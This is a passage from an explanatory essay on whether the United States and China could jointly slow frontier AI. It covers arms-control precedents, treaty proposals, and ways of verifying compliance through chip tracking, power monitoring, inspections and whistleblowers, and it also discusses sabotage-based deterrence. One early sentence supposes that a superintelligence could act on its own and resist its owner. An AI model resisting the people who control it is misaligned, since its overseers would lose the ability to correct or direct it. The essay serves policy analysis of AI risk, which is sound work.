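Nixon and Bush could order their armed forces to get rid of weapons the government owned. Private companies own frontier AI and earn money from it, so an American president would probably need their consent or a new law to impose a lasting slowdown. Xi has more power over Chinese companies, but would still have to weigh the economic cost.

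Foreign governments may see little difference between a company and its state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as evidence of American state power. If Beijing thinks this way, it may doubt that the United States has slowed down when only some American companies have.

Patell and Guest study a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They give two reasons to doubt it. First, the gains from breaking the promise might one day be so large that no ordinary penalty would deter an aggressive government. Second, a government's intentions may change, either because new leaders take over or because great power makes existing leaders more ambitious. The second problem also affected older agreements. For example, President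 George W. Bush withdrew in 2002 from the missile-defence treaty that Nixon had signed in 1972. A joint slowdown depends less on such promises, because it would delay when either side would have overwhelming power.

AI may also endanger the country that builds it. A nuclear weapon can explode by accident, but a superintelligence could act on its own and resist its owner. A state that expected to lose control of superintelligence would have good reason to hold back even if its rival didn't, as long as holding back made it safer. Biological weapons are the closest precedent. Nixon warned of their "potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics.

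But the Soviet government knew about the same danger and accepted it. Its programme continued for years after its anthrax killed Soviet citizens. The risk a weapon poses to the state building it therefore does not guarantee restraint, especially if leaders can hide accidents from the public.

### Whether the successes are a fair sample

Someone who wants an AI treaty can easily pick out the few arms agreements that worked and find something they have in common. Biological weapons may look useless now partly because states gave them up. Failed agreements are also common. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists early rules on submarines, aerial bombing and poison gas that states sincerely wanted but could not follow in wartime. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen international nuclear agreements with verification requirements,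 but only two major ones for other weapons since the Second World War.

This is a strong objection to using the successes to estimate how likely an AI agreement is. But one genuine exception is enough to refute the claim that rivalry makes restraint impossible. Nixon's advisers judged that biological weapons had little military value before he renounced them, so that judgement was not hindsight. Coe and Vaynman also tested their theory on both failures and successes. Their comparison of battleships with aircraft is especially useful because the same governments were negotiating about both in the same period.

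Other sceptics doubt that the successes were worth much. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the international order and its rivals want to overturn it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington is reluctant to act on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The Soviet biological programme supports the institute's complaint. Trachtenberg's argument is too sweeping, because the Soviet Union also opposed the American-led order and still kept to limits that served its interests.

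The current climate for arms control is also poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a draft treaty, uses precedents to show that states can put such measures into effect, not that the measures will work.

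For AI, the harm a state would suffer if its rival cheated may matter more than the number of past limits that succeeded. The United States could tolerate Soviet cheating on biological weapons because it had a nuclear arsenal to deter an attack. A nuclear arsenal would also protect a country that slowed its AI while a rival secretly continued, unless the rival's AI became good enough to disable the arsenal.

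## How an agreement to slow together could work and be checked

A country with a nuclear arsenal may suffer less harm if a rival secretly breaks an agreement to slow AI, but it would still want to catch the rival early. The fourth premise of the argument from rivalry is that nobody could do this. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) suggests that his view might change if China cooperated. American officials would need to verify that cooperation, and some limits are much easier to check than others.

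### What an agreement might limit

Amodei's September essay describes four levels of agreement, which the Associated Press lists from the most feasible to the least:

- a ban on "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as making biological weapons or helping users to make them;
- tests of new models for cyber and biological dangers before release, possibly through a global standards body;
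- a "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself;
- a full slowdown or pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

Most governments would give up little by agreeing to ban narrow uses of AI, but such a ban would be hard to check. A state could run a model in a closed laboratory to help design a biological weapon. Outsiders could at least test whether the models companies offer to the public refuse such requests.

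Testing before release is easier to check because companies release models in public. Washington already does something similar at home. The Center for American Progress reports that the Trump administration created a secret licensing system for frontier models, used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks, and had OpenAI agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The system exempts Chinese open models, so for a time Washington restricted American companies' releases more than their Chinese rivals'. It accepted a commercial cost to American companies that Chinese developers did not share, although this was not a slowdown.

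Amodei argues that a speed limit on self-improving AI would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is weaker for checking compliance, because satellites could count missile silos, but a model that is improving its successor may run on the same chips that serve customers.

Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. Inspectors enforcing a speed limit would therefore have to watch much smaller sites and tell AI research apart from other work. A cap on training may be easier to check, even though Amodei places it at his politically hardest level, above the speed limit. Amodei considers evaluators inside companies the key to verifying any such promise. But Beijing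 is unlikely to trust an American non-profit, so both governments would have to choose the evaluators.

Others have proposed stopping the development of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Roussel and colleagues list the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, and cite polling in which 64% of Americans agreed that superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That objection applies to one country stopping alone, which the statement does not call for, though it also does not explain how countries would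 stop together.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation where Barnett works, has drafted a treaty that does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Barnett co-wrote, measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Developers could not use more than 10^24 operations to train a model, and would need approval and monitoring above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would start at a quarter of that. People could still use existing models, but nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Governments would also restrict research into better algorithms.

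The Center for American Progress wanted much less from the US-China dialogue. It proposed a "red phone" for urgent safety concerns, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require slower development, a working group on pacing, a declaration that both countries would publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents. It took the phrase "genuine security threat" from a post by China's state broadcaster, which wanted to separate such threats from ordinary technological competition. In the same post, the broadcaster said Washington should first show that its rules bound American companies, for example through third-party audits. Two weeks after the proposals appeared, the presidents approved an incident channel and further talks, but no shared definition of a threat.

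| Proposal | What it would limit | Threshold | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's speed limit, in the version for American law | Use of a new model to improve later ones | A significantly more capable model | 60 to 90 days per model, or longer |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | No number | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and some research | Ban above 10^24 operations, monitoring above 10^22 | Possibly decades |
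| Center for American Progress | Nothing yet | A "genuine security threat", which the two sides would define | None |

Governments could also limit risk directly instead of limiting compute. AI Futures Project describes rules that would give companies a reason to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient, and would let them advance whenever they had a strong safety case. It admits that such rules depend on subjective judgements, which a careless or malicious government could abuse. Two rival governments would also find it much harder to agree on how risky a model is than on how many chips it was trained on.

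### Finding the chips

To check a limit on training, inspectors need to know all the places where training could happen. Few companies can make the chips for frontier AI. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they use, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, therefore think that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production at any factory that kept inspectors out.

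No international system yet exists to verify an agreement to slow AI. Verification would get harder if China developed its own chip supply chain, as American export controls encourage it to do, because inspectors would then need access to more factories, many of them Chinese.

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the data centres that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could probably find many more. Epoch AI has also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

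Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mostly by their cooling equipment. A data centre of that size holds about 10,000 H100s, more than 600 times the draft treaty's limit of 16. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer records. A state that planned to cheat would hide its chips before signing. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban may stockpile chips, or refuse to let a rival count those in military data centres.

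### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can count its chips and return to check that nobody has moved them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites the precedent of the United States and Russia, which inspected each other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year. It describes inspections as especially useful against a developer that spreads one training run over many small sites, because inspectors who find a single site may uncover the whole operation.

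But inspectors can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of equipment that could help. Security features inside the chip could keep a log of its work, taps on the network could record the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure how much power the chips use. Inspectors could then rerun part of the declared work on a computer that both sides had secured and check that the results match.

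Inspectors could also compare a data centre's power use with the computing work its owner declares. If the power use suggests that the chips were busy all month, but the declared work would have taken only half that time, the owner would need to explain the difference. This check is only as good as the measurements. An inspector who could measure the work to within 5% might miss a project using 5,000 of a data centre's 100,000 chips.

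Researchers made some progress on these methods in 2026:

- *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents software that looks for undeclared training in the data that chips report about themselves.
- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, as evidence that inspectors could later compare with what the owner declared.
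- *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 matches the work its owner has declared.

None of this is ready for use against a determined government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software can recognise training accurately when the data centre's operator cooperates, but that nobody had systematically tested it against an operator who disguised the work. Inspectors can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round both the chip features and the external devices until much more research is done.

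A crude method that would work sooner is for the owners to switch the chips off and let inspectors from the rival state confirm that they have no power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable even if every other check fails. But Barnett points out that the owners would also lose the income from running existing models. A short, total pause at known sites may therefore be easier to verify today than a long, partial slowdown, but it would be much harder to get anyone to agree to it.

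### Spies and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies already watch rival countries' AI projects and need no treaty to continue. They can intercept messages, recruit sources, and follow purchases of chips and power equipment. They can also look for undeclared sites, which network taps and power sensors at declared sites would miss. But an agency that finds evidence of cheating may be unable to show it to other governments without exposing its source, and the accused state can deny everything.

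Baker and colleagues say whistleblower programmes are also ready for use, because they need no new technology. A treaty could require each country to let staff report violations confidentially to an international body, and other countries could offer whistleblowers asylum. A Chinese engineer would still be taking a great risk, as would an American who revealed a classified project.

The chance that somebody reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each person has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 500 staff has a 92% chance of exposure within a year, while a project with 20 staff has a 10% chance. AI that does the work of researchers would let governments run secret projects with fewer staff, which would make exposure less likely.

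Keeping track of researchers is particularly important for checking limits on research. MIRI estimates in its draft treaty that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview many of them, and rival governments might notice if leading researchers disappeared from public life. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a state could still cheat by developing forbidden methods on a small secret cluster and then using them in a permitted training run on a large, monitored one. Inspectors would have to examine the permitted run for methods they had not seen before, and might discover the cheating only after the new model existed.

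### How early a breach would be seen

How much warning other countries get depends on the size of the banned training run and the number of hidden chips. The figures below assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed:

| Hidden chips | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16, the draft treaty's limit | 5 years | 500 years |
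| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years |
| 5,000, or 5% of a large data centre | 6 days | 19 months |
| 10,000, about the fewest that satellites reliably spot | 3 days | 10 months |

A lower limit on the number of operations in a training run is safer if everyone obeys it, but a higher limit is easier to enforce. With a limit of 10^24 operations, a data centre just small enough to avoid detection by satellite could finish a banned run in three days, so inspectors would have to find the chips before the run started. With a limit of 10^26, the same site would need ten months, which leaves time for a leak, a defector or a suspicious electricity bill to expose it.

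If a forbidden model were discovered only after it had been trained, the violation would be hard to undo. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a state could never prove that it had deleted every copy. Other countries would then have to check how chips everywhere were being used, not just whether they were training new models. Such checks may already be necessary, because Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially speed up AI research, and companies now use their models for that purpose.

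Even imperfect inspections can change whether a state should pause. In the worked example in which a catastrophe is three times as bad as victory is good, a state should pause only if it is at least 81% sure that its rival will. Suppose a government is 60% sure its rival is complying, and inspectors would catch a violator 65% of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the government should now be 81% sure, which is just enough to justify pausing.

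Three independent methods that would each catch a violator 30% of the time would together catch one 66% of the time. Baker and colleagues count six largely independent layers of checks: the three kinds of equipment, plus whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. But a violator could evade several of these at once by working at an undeclared data centre, because the sensors and taps would be only at declared ones.

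Early detection also means a state can be less sure that its rival will pause before pausing itself. In the same example, a state that pauses while its rival races ends up 0.425 worse off than if it had raced too. If it found out soon enough to lose only half of that, it would need to be 68% sure that its rival would pause, instead of 81%. If it lost only a tenth, 30% would be enough. A moderately reliable check that gives results within weeks may therefore be more useful than a nearly perfect one that takes a year.

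### Sabotage as an alternative

Even without an agreement, states might keep each other from racing ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. No state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, because each expects its rivals to sabotage such a project. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks on the project's training runs and, if those failed, attack its data centres with missiles.

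Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that the major powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate and to build data centres far from cities. The idea's great attraction is that it requires no trust or inspectors.

Deterrence through the threat of sabotage requires each state to see what its rival is doing, which is harder without inspectors. A government can't sabotage a data centre it hasn't found, and the threat gives states a reason to hide their chips and spread them out. A breakthrough may also come from a better algorithm instead of a bigger data centre. A government that waits for proof that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may act too late, but one that acts on weaker evidence may attack a data centre that was only serving customers.

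The other main objection is that sabotage could start a war. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither could be sure how the other would respond to a missile strike on its territory. Katzke and Futerman treat the danger of such an attack as a reason not to race, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on it to keep the peace. The danger can keep the peace only if both sides know what would provoke an attack. Nuclear powers know what a nuclear attack looks like, but AI improves a little with each new model, and nobody has defined the point at which ordinary progress becomes a bid for dominance.

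An agreement could supply that definition, along with regular information about each side's projects. The threat of sabotage could help enforce the agreement. MIRI's draft treaty allows its members to disrupt a forbidden project if diplomacy and sanctions fail, so it also risks escalation. But it would give an accused state a chance to admit inspectors before anyone attacked.

### Objections to slowing together

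Better algorithms may make any limit on compute obsolete. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. When the draft treaty takes effect, 16 chips would need five years to perform 10^24 operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 20 months after one year and in seven months after two. At the fastest estimated rate, 60 times a year, the training would take one month after the first year.

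MIRI's answer is to restrict research as well as training. Barnett thinks some such restrictions are necessary for any slowdown lasting more than a few months, and Lifland believes a slowdown needs to last many years. This objection is the hardest to meet, because restrictions on research depend on watching a fairly small number of people, and that stops working once AI can do their jobs.

Hidden sites are less of a long-term problem if governments can track new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would then need to search mainly at the start of an agreement, because the hidden stock of chips could not grow. Old chips would also break down. But algorithms may improve enough in a few years that a hidden stock that is harmless today could train a dangerous model, so this argument depends on how well the agreement restricts research.

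Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China Will Never Trust Each Other on AI* that the United States and China can make a deal without trust if they agree on warning signs and on brakes they can enforce. Each needs only enough confidence that the other is also constrained. Many people think the two countries distrust each other too much to make a deal. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that the necessary cooperation was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

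The Center for American Progress adds that the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to cooperate, because an out-of-control AI could cause chaos that threatens its rule. The party may well expect such an AI to come from an American company under pressure from investors. That would give Beijing a reason to want American developers to slow down, but not necessarily to slow its own.

Countries outside the agreement could keep developing AI. In its draft treaty, MIRI estimates that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up with them within a couple of years. MIRI expects most countries to join if those two lead, and proposes export controls and sanctions for the rest. The concentration of chipmaking helps, since a country that can't buy advanced chips will struggle to build frontier AI, but it will need fewer chips as algorithms improve.

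An agreement might also protect whoever is ahead. In a response to Amodei's essay quoted by the Associated Press, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, complained that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would set the limits for everyone. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to restrict trade to get a deal both can accept.

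A threat like that could easily confirm Beijing's suspicion that the real purpose is containment. The terms of the agreement may matter more. A low, fixed ceiling such as the draft treaty's would let China catch up, and MIRI openly accepts that the United States would lose its lead. A limit on the rate of progress would preserve more of that lead. Washington will prefer the rate limit and Beijing the fixed ceiling, so even two governments that were equally afraid of AI would have to bargain over which to adopt.

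Finally, a slowdown would delay the benefits of AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The draft treaty would let people keep using today's models and develop specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars, but they would still go without some of the benefits of more capable AI.

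Whether a delay is worth it depends on how much safer it makes people. About 60 million people die each year. Even if advanced AI could prevent all those deaths, a one-year delay that reduced the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save more lives, on average, than it lost, because 1% of the world's population is more than 80 million people. On the same assumptions, a delay that reduced the risk by only a tenth of a point would lose more lives than it saved. The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for delay. It also assumes that both countries keep the agreement.
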